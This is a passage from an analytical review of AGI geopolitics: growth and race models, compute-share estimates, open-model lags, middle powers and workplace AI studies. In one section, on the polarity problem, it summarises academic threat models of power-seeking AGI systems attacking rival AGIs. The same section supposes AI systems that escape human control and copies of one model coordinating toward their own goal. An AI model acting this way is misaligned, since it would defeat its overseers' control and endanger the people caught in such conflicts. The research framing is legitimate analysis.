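The effective number of powers depends on whether one counts states or the groups inside them. Suppose five equally strong states each contain ten equally strong groups, such as parties, companies, unions and regional governments. Counting states gives 5, and counting groups gives 50. If one group in each state then takes all the power from the other nine, the count of groups falls to 5, while the count of states stays the same.

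Rivalry among the five could contribute to this concentration. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that rely on people for defence and administration to fall behind those that hand more of this work to AI. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens might lose ground to one that did not. With more poles, each government would face pressure to keep up with more rivals, unless governments agreed on limits.

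In the past, rivalry often had the opposite effect. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whose work Kulveit and colleagues draw on, argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the money and men they needed to fight wars. Over time, this bargaining helped produce parliaments and wider rights. With AGI, a ruler preparing for war might bargain with chip makers and power companies instead.

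Beckley subtracts the costs of a population when he measures a country's power. Today those costs support the people who produce most of what the country has. If machines produced it instead, a ruler who cared mainly about power abroad would gain by spending less on the people at home.

Having several poles limits what governments can do to each other much more than what they can do to their own people. It could still offer some protection, since dissidents could find refuge in another state and companies could move to escape a hostile government. But these options help less if every pole has automated its security forces and none needs more workers.

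## Formal models of races, growth and offence against defence

The first state to build AGI keeps its advantage only until its rivals build it too. The value of that advantage depends on how fast the state can grow in the meantime and whether it can attack its rivals before they can defend themselves. Formal models assign numbers to these factors, but most of the numbers are guesses, so the models are better at showing which factors matter than at predicting who will win.

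### How a lead in growth changes a country's share

Suppose one country produces 25 percent of world output, about the American share today, and AGI raises its growth to 30 percent a year while everyone else keeps growing at 3 percent. At the start, its output is one-third of the rest of the world's. That ratio rises by a factor of 1.26 each year (1.30 divided by 1.03) and reaches 1 after 4.7 years, when the country produces half of world output.

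If the rest of the world gets AGI one year later and then also grows at 30 percent, the ratio rises for only one year, from 0.33 to 0.42, and the country's share stops rising at about 30 percent.

The same lag is worth more if growth later accelerates, because the leader reaches each faster rate first. Once both sides have reached the final rate, the ratio is:

final ratio = starting ratio × (final growth factor / original growth factor)^(lag in years)

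If growth ends up at 100 percent a year, the growth factor is 2. A one-year lag then gives a ratio of 1/3 × 2/1.03, or 0.65, so the country's share settles at about 39 percent. The table shows the final share for other lags and rates.

| Lag | Growth ends at 30% a year | Growth ends at 100% a year | Output ends up doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 27% | 32% | 57% |
| One year | 30% | 39% | 84% |
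| Two years | 35% | 56% | 99% |

Other poles can remain even if the leader's share grows. Suppose the rest of the world consists of three countries that each start with the same output as the leader. If growth is 100 percent a year and they lag by one year, each would still have about half the leader's output, and the effective number of powers would fall only from 4 to 3.6. If they lag by two years, each would have 27 percent of the leader's output, the same as Lind's median great power. In reality, output outside the two largest economies is much less concentrated, so most countries would start below 27 percent and fall further.

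Growth of 30 percent is also far above what many models predict. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) projects that an economy using autonomous AI agents would grow an average of 3.8 percentage points faster per year between 2025 and 2045 than one using AI only as a tool. If the country in the example grew only that much faster than everyone else, it would need about 30 years to reach half of world output. If other countries followed one year later, its share would barely change.

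### Whether one country could outgrow the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme case. With AGI and capable robots, an economy could turn its output into more workers, who would produce still more output, so growth could keep accelerating. In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy eight times as large as another grows eight times as fast. The largest economy eventually produces nearly everything, even if all countries get AGI at the same time.

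Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. A country with 25 percent of world output could not outgrow a trading bloc with the other 75 percent unless it first reached more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could pass half. It notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

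However, no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and a sudden end to trade would hurt the leader too. Forethought thinks a leader might accept that harm if its economy was growing fast enough to recover within months, or might end trade with its rivals gradually.

The spread of technology is a much harder problem for the leader. Its rivals can copy inventions that it had to discover, buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own models on the answers of an AI that its companies sell. Those companies would also want foreign customers. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build better machines in existing German factories. The new robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

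Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow everyone else only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies extending today's controls on AI chips. Even if the bloc succeeded, some of its members could later be outgrown by the rest. If 51 of 100 equal countries can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding promises might prevent this, but members without either would have good reason to keep outsiders competitive.

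A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying. Once AI systems do the research, few people will know the important secrets, and there will be no human colleagues for a spy to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But factories and robots might take years to multiply after software progress slows, which would give followers time to get equally good AI and build their own factories.

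Forethought also judges it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquired $1 trillion of factories and robots, those assets would have to double every month for nine months to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. The original analysis estimated a doubling time of about one year just after AGI. Its author later thought the company's chances were better, because rapid progress in software might first produce systems well beyond AGI.

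### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

The largest shares in the table require growth to become very fast, and the most likely cause would be AI that speeds up the development of better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when this feedback would sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing.

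Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research measures progress relative to the effort behind it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, needing a third of the compute for the same result, and that research effort has also tripled each year. The return is therefore about 1, and effort must triple each time efficiency triples to keep up the pace.

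Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For AI to supply all the extra effort, those 7 points would have to make research three times as productive, a gain of about 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so 7 points make research only about 1.9 times as productive. On these figures, the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration, though the researchers add that it has been getting stronger.

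The margin is small compared with the uncertainty. One estimate the paper cites has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If everything else stayed the same, the required gain would fall to about 7 percent per point, and 9 percent would be more than enough. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold, which would raise the requirement. The 9 percent figure comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. In a note about the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

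Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI, and was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it has more direct evidence about its research than outsiders do. The finding fits Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. AI can still help a company's research a great deal without making its progress self-sustaining.

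A shortage of chips could stop an acceleration after it began, since experiments and other work outside final training runs took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Progress could also stop because some improvements have little room left. If software already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, no amount of intelligence can more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish skills useful for AI research from skills useful across the economy. A country's AI could become very good at improving algorithms while its factories and hospitals changed little, so the country's lead in output would be much smaller than its lead in AI.

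*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the delay before a better AI makes research more productive, and for the growing difficulty of further progress. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that AI capability could grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if the time each round of improvement took shrank towards zero. Even with rounds of fixed length, progress could be faster than exponential, because each round might bring a larger gain than the one before. A lead of one or two rounds could then keep growing.

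### When a lead closes and when it grows

A lead can grow even without AI that improves itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two blocs with gaps in AI quality, in how widely they use AI and in the hardware they have to run it. A leader that uses AI more widely learns from experience and improves it, which encourages still wider use. Diffusion and saturation work in the opposite direction. When hardware is plentiful and AI quality tends to converge, the gap grows if

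β × ρ > λx × λz

where β is how strongly use improves AI, ρ is how strongly better AI increases use, and λx and λz are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If both gaps would close at 20 percent a year, the right-hand side is only 0.04. Values of 0.3 for β and ρ give 0.09, enough to make the lead grow.

Scarce hardware can slow this process, but it can also protect the leader, which can use its higher income to buy more chips and data centres. If the leader had 100 times the follower's income and invested a tenth of it in hardware, the follower would have to spend all its income for ten years to match one year of that investment.

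Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of those runs involved AI that improved itself. A longer head start made large gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew the parameter for self-reinforcing AI progress evenly from a range between −0.3 and 0.5, and any value above zero makes the gap grow. About five-eighths of the runs were therefore certain to diverge whatever the other parameters were. A narrower range around or below zero would have produced far more convergence. The finding that the follower does better by acting early than late depends less on this choice, because the follower has much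 less to invest in catching up by the time the leader has five times its income.

### Games between states racing to AGI

Growth models leave out countries' choices to fight, cheat or cooperate, which game theory adds. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who each choose a policy towards the other. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would do best by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. In Root's version, both countries choose sabotage, even though cooperation gives the highest economic growth.

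The payoffs below are invented to show the logic, with the American payoff first.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States gains one point by choosing sabotage, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 1 point each, when they would have got 3 each if neither had.

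Repeated play normally makes cooperation easier, because a player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in later ones. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation is enough to sustain cooperation if the game has at least a one-in-three chance of continuing after each round. But a breakthrough in AGI might end the game by leaving one side unable to retaliate. Root finds that repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do the prospect of AGI "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike.

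Root's final version adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not do what its makers intend. These can make cooperation on nonproliferation worthwhile. In the example, suppose each country that chooses sabotage creates a danger that takes 1.5 points from both countries. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 from cooperating, so cooperation becomes the better choice for both. But this works only if a country's choice changes the danger. If its leaders think a catastrophe is equally likely whatever they do, the expected loss is the same for every option and gives them no reason to cooperate.

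A game can also include an option that a government does not have in practice. If Mazarr is right that threats of large-scale sabotage are not credible, the two countries might race without sabotaging each other, which could leave more room for a third country to catch up. Root's model has only two players, so it cannot show what a third would do.

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a different choice, namely how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Each team has a level of skill and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster. Each team gets 0 if there is a disaster, 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity between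 the teams.

When two teams know each other's skill, the skill gap between them limits how safe the leader can be. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s minus the gap. This is worthwhile for the follower if s × e is larger than the gap, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by e, or 1 if that is lower. With a gap of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent.

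More teams can increase the danger because the top two are likely to be closer in skill. If skill is random and evenly distributed, the average gap between the top two is a third of the whole range with two teams and a sixth with five. More information can also increase the danger, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. This conflicts with Kreps's hope that rivals would be calmer if they could observe each other's progress.

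The race model implies that a close contest among many capable states, which favours a multipolar world, could also be the most dangerous way to reach AGI. But the model assumes that the first AI decides the whole outcome. If coming second still had value, as it would for a country with nuclear weapons and a large economy, teams would have less reason to take risks. The model also leaves out safety agreements, which might be easier for states to reach if none of them expected to win outright.

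### Attack and defence when everyone improves

AGI could improve attack and defence at the same time, and the two effects may not cancel out. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks in "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019). In their models, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

In a ground war, a defender with few troops has to leave parts of its border unguarded, so an attacker with a larger force can send more soldiers through the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole border, adding troops on both sides helps the attacker much less.

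A simplified cyberattack shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently, each finding the same fraction. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws it finds that the defender missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
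| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Giving both sides better AI therefore helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Even when both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, there is still a 63 percent chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw, and one may be enough. New software also brings new flaws, so a defender might never reach the safer part of the table.

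Whether the attacker or the defender improves faster matters even more. If the attacker finds 90 percent of 100 flaws and the defender finds only 50 percent, the attacker has 45 usable flaws. If those figures are reversed, the attacker has 5. Organizations with access to the same AGI would not necessarily find and repair flaws equally well, because a bank can afford to check its software continuously, while a small hospital may not have anyone to install the repairs.

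For smaller states, wide access could therefore be dangerous at first, because individuals and weak groups would gain new ways to do harm while many defenders still had too little protection. Later, a middle power that could afford thorough defence might become much harder to coerce, and so closer to being a pole. A poor state might stay at the stage where more AI on both sides mostly helps its attackers. The pattern may not hold for every weapon, since Garfinkel and Dafoe derived it from particular kinds of conflict in which defenders can eventually cover the weak points.

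### Why counting AGI systems differs from counting states

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future "unipolar" if one superintelligent AI system shapes it and "multipolar" if several do. Their "polarity problem" is the question of how likely a unipolar future is. They consider AGI systems that seek power and act on their own goals, not tools that governments direct.

In their basic model, the first AGI starts preparing an attack as soon as it can, and the second starts preparing a defence as soon as it can. The first wins if

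attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the second system is 30 days behind and needs 10 days to prepare its defence. An attack that takes 35 days to prepare succeeds, because the defence is not ready until day 40. An attack that takes 45 days comes too late, and both systems survive. If both AGIs take the same time to develop these abilities, that time makes no difference, since it delays attack and defence equally.

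In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the lag is months while attack and defence take days. With their illustrative probabilities, the chance that only one AGI survives is at least 92 percent. This result depends heavily on assuming that every AGI attacks automatically, cannot bargain and faces only one rival, though they relax some of these assumptions in later versions.

They think several systems would probably be safer for people than one. If each AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner probably won't share them, but about a tenth of a large population would. People might also influence events by joining a coalition, as small states do. But wars between AGI systems could kill people who had no part in them, and the systems that share human values might be too few to protect anyone.

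The number of independent AGI systems can differ from the number of powerful states in either direction. Five rival systems that had escaped human control could all run in American data centres, which would make the world multipolar by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's count without giving any other country power. Five states could also each run their own copies of the same model. There could then be five poles if the copies obeyed their separate governments, but perhaps only one if they worked together towards a goal of their own.

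The timing condition also applies differently to states. In the basic model, the second AGI cannot start its defence until it has developed. A nuclear-armed state already has a defence when its rival builds AGI, so it may survive even if its own AGI is years behind. For a middle power without that protection, the lag could matter as much as it does in the model.

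## Measurements of who holds AI capability today

Hundreds of millions of people use AI, and an organization with a few hundred thousand dollars can run a good open-weight model on its own machines. Few can build a frontier system, because most of the compute needed is in one country. Nearly all the figures are estimates, since companies and governments rarely say how many chips they have.

### Access to build

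Analysts often say that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China 15 percent. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated these shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources. They found about 500 systems that had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when they opened, and added up the performance by country. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, gave the same split for May 2025. But Pilz and colleagues' list covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so the shares are right only if the missing systems are spread across countries in much the same way, as they believe.

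Epoch's newer count uses customs records and data on domestic production instead of announcements. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, these sources suggest that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share is lower than in the older count, but the methods are too different for this to show a decline. Within the newer count, the American share is rising. *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, gives Epoch's yearly figures as 60 to 63 percent of new compute in 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

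A third count, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), sorts chips by owner, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. It gives China the smallest share of all.

| Count | United States | China | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | Performance of publicly known AI supercomputers, by location |
| Epoch AI, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | Computing power of AI chips, by destination |
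| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Over 70%, counting five companies only | Just over 5% | Computing power of AI chips, by owner |

The count by owner leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit) by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total is about 20 million. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share from just over 5 percent to around 8 percent.

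Rented chips matter most for training. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 was in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia. Because these clusters are large, they made up a third of the compute China could use to train the most advanced models. Such estimates are very rough. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two separate methods gave a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk was confident of that figure only to within an order of magnitude.

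The effective number of powers, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, comes out low on any of these counts. Treating everyone outside the two leaders as a single holder with 10 percent gives:

1 / (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²) = 1 / 0.595 ≈ 1.7

Dividing that last 10 percent equally among ten countries barely changes the effective number. Epoch's shares since 2022 give about 1.8. For new compute in the first half of 2026, the American share is large enough to keep the number below 1.65, however the rest is divided. Military spending is much less concentrated, with an effective number of 7.4.

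The calculation leaves out companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Counting owners instead of countries gives an effective number of at most about 9. It would be that high only if the four companies other than Google had equal shares and every other owner had a tiny one. No company's share is close to that of the United States, but all five are subject to the US government.

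A country's share of compute also doesn't show how the chips are used. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from companies such as Microsoft and Google, and Epoch AI points out that the leading developers are not using much of the world's supply. Some of the rest serves customers in other countries. A country's share therefore better indicates how much compute it could put into frontier AI than how much it does.

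Forecasts show little change by the end of the decade. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects that the American share of AI data centre power capacity will rise from 67 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2030, with China at about 5 percent and the United Kingdom at 3. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes a wider spread of compute in 2031, with China at 15 percent, Europe at 5 and other countries outside the United States at 11. That would leave the United States with 69 percent, and the effective number would still be just under 2.

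Companies have paid for most of this compute. Pilz and colleagues found that the private share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23, though Chinese government investment funds complicate that comparison. Capital spending in 2026 is projected at $764 billion for the largest US technology companies and about $102 billion for the largest Chinese ones. That ratio of 7.5 is close to the ratio in Epoch's count of compute.

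China does better when analysts count models. Segal reports that the United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe 3. These totals give an effective number of 1.8. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, calculates a concentration index for frontier models, which is the same sum of squares multiplied by 10,000. The index is near 500 for firms, an effective number of about 20, and above 5,000 for countries, an effective number below 2. Many firms can train a model that makes such a list, but they are overwhelmingly American or Chinese. A count of models gives a minor release the same weight as the world's best system.

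China leads in AI researchers. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports a Carnegie China study of 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Roughly 4,100 of them went on to work in China and 3,500 in the United States. Of those working in China, 97 percent had trained there, compared with only 34 percent for the United States, which therefore depends much more on immigration.

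Chips are China's main weakness. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Even so, China is the only country besides the United States with substantial amounts of everything needed to build frontier AI.

### Access to run

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They compared scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the average gap was 8 points. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so an average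 over several models is more informative than a comparison of any one pair.

The lag is longer on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber tasks in October 2026, and about seven months for a test in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, although some of the private testing used outside hosting services, which may have made the open models perform worse. All these figures compare released models, so the lag behind systems that companies keep for internal use is longer.

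Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of whether people can do paid work with a model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025. They think later open models are useful for such work, because GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

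Chinese companies publish the leading open models, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. In Epoch's data from May 2026, the highest-scoring American open model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, which scored almost 11 points below Kimi K2.6. People who want to run a good model themselves therefore depend heavily on a few Chinese companies continuing to give theirs away. These companies may not always do so. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a hosted service, as American companies do with their best systems.

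These companies stay close behind partly because they can train on the answers of American models. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the American advantage in training compute would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. This training makes up roughly half of that lead. If American companies found a way to prevent it, open-weight models could fall further behind even if chip ownership stayed the same.

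A ministry or hospital group could afford the equipment to run a leading open model, but most individuals could not. Moonshot's K2 models have about a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters fill 500 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least seven H100s. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the total is a few hundred thousand dollars. Individuals can run smaller models instead. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less before.

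Serving a whole country takes much more compute, so the distribution of compute matters again. ABP Live, an Indian news outlet, reports that India has 1.6 percent of the world's AI compute. The United States could therefore run about 45 times as many copies of the same free model as India, although India has four times as many people.

The effect of a four-month lag depends on how much AI improves in that time. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI research becomes about 9 percent more productive with each point a model gains on the Epoch index. A gap of 8 points would then make a team with the best closed model twice as productive as one limited to open models. If scores started rising twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be 16 points, and the first team would be four times as productive. The difference in capability can therefore grow even if the lag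 stays constant. Most work does not resemble AI research, however, and a school or a tax office might lose very little by using a model a few months behind the best.

A model that is months behind can also do damage. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Z.ai cannot withdraw the model from people who have already downloaded it.

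### Access to use

Use of AI has spread faster and further than the ability to run or build it. Karpathy cited 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. "How People Use ChatGPT" (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, put the figure for July of that year at 700 million, or about 10 percent of the world's adults, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported 800 million by October. These counts rely on OpenAI's records and include almost nobody in China, where OpenAI does not offer the service.

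Rich countries still use AI more than poor ones. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that about 25 percent of working-age people in the global North had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14 percent in the global South. It used data from devices running its software and adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The adjustment is probably least reliable in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone.

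OpenAI reported that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest. Microsoft found that the gap in AI use between the Global North and South widened slightly during the same year. Both can be true. If use doubles from 3 to 6 percent in a poor country and rises from 25 to 30 percent in a rich one, the poor country has grown faster but is further behind. Faster growth in poor countries is encouraging but weak evidence for the claim that smaller actors gain relatively more, since a person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as much as one who runs agents all day.

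Small, rich countries are ahead of the United States in AI adoption. Microsoft put adoption at 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 61 percent in Singapore and 28 percent in the United States. If Ding is right that countries rise by spreading a technology through their economies, the Emirates and Singapore are well placed to get richer from AI, though both depend on foreign models and chips.

Revenue is another measure of use. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet Heffernan notes that Chinese models often lead in the amount of text processed on OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many different models. Low prices explain much of the difference. Revenue also excludes people who run a downloaded model, because they pay its developer nothing.

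The price of AI at any given level of ability has fallen steeply. Epoch estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. "The Price of Progress" (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found a slower decline, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. According to Epoch, DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost.

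Researchers disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper for the work people now want. Newer models write out much longer chains of reasoning, and agents may work for hours. If the price per word falls to a tenth but a task takes 20 times as many words, the task costs twice as much. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in "Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?" (2026) that the cost of having agents complete the longest tasks they can manage has been rising quickly. Prices can fall for old abilities while rising at the frontier. A small company can then soon buy last year's best performance for very little, but the combination favours rich users because they can buy thousands of hours of this year's best.

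### What middle powers hold

No middle power has a large share of compute, but several control something that both leaders need.

| Place | Main assets | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips | American components in those machines |
| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip | American help against a Chinese attack |
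| South Korea | Most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | American chip designs and military protection |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | American models and military protection |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Cheap energy and a great deal of capital | American chips and technology companies |
| France | Nuclear electricity and Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer | Foreign chips, and foreign capital for its largest planned site |
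| India | A huge market and many engineers | Foreign chips and models |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* stresses how much of the industry depends on a single Taiwanese company, TSMC. Asia supplies 65 percent of the world's AI-related exports, according to Allianz Trade research reported by The Asset. So although the United States owns most of the finished compute, it depends on other countries to make it. China depends on them even more. Epoch calculates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in semiconductor supply as the American economy.

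In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that such a position is valuable in almost every technological future because it makes the United States reluctant to cut a country off. It is most valuable if progress is fast and the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives is large. If that gap is small, a country can get most of the benefit by adopting open models quickly.

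Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, judge that Europe has only limited leverage over the AI industry, even though ASML is European. One reason to doubt this leverage is that it would work slowly. If ASML stopped selling new chipmaking machines, existing factories would continue to make chips with the ones they have, so a shortage would take a long time to build up. An American company can cut off foreign users of its models in a day, as Anthropic did on Washington's orders in June 2026. Suppliers would also hurt themselves by using their leverage. Taiwan's TSMC, for example, earns much of its income from the American companies it would be threatening.

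Acting together, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could stop the production of nearly all leading AI chips, and neither the United States nor China could replace that production for years. But all four rely on the United States for protection, so they are unlikely to join forces against it. They could threaten China more credibly, and that would strengthen the American side of a bipolar order.

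The Gulf states have used money and energy to pursue AI capability. Epoch's 2025 data include a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a 1.5-gigawatt site in Saudi Arabia. A large nuclear reactor supplies roughly 0.9 gigawatts. South Korea, France and India also had plans for sites of 1 to 3 gigawatts. Many of the completion dates are guesses, and some of these sites may never open.

Even a finished data centre may give its host country little control. The Emirati company G42 is to build the Abu Dhabi campus but will operate it with American companies. Malaysia already has some of Asia's largest AI data centres, and Chinese companies appear to be the main users of several of them. A host government that seized such a site would still need engineers to run the equipment and a foreign supplier to replace the chips.

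Countries find AI researchers as hard to secure as chips. In Carnegie China's data, only 10 percent of the elite AI researchers who took their first degree in India now work there, the lowest rate of any country or region in the study. Most build AI for other countries, though better data centres in India might persuade more of them to stay.

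## Trials and workplace studies of what users gain from AI

The same AI model can help a beginner do an expert's work or help the expert get further ahead. Researchers have tested which happens by giving AI to some people or firms, often at random, and comparing them with others without it. Beginners gained most in several early studies, but stronger users tended to gain more when people had to judge the AI's advice for themselves.

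### Studies in which weaker workers gained most

In "Generative AI at Work" (2023), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents. Their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average, and new and less skilled agents resolved 34 percent more. The most skilled agents did not benefit significantly, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in business.

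If a new agent resolves two problems an hour and an experienced one resolves three, a 34 percent gain raises the new agent's rate to almost 2.7, or 89 percent of the experienced agent's rate, up from 67 percent. The assistant could have this effect because its training data included successful agents' conversations, so it suggested methods that beginners had not yet learned.

Programmers showed a similar pattern. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three company experiments with 4,867 developers, in which a randomly chosen group got an AI assistant that suggests code as they type. Developers using it completed 26 percent more tasks on average, though this estimate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and less experienced developers gained more. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on new products alone or in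 teams, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as teams without it, which supports Karpathy's view that AI gives individuals some of what organizations already have.

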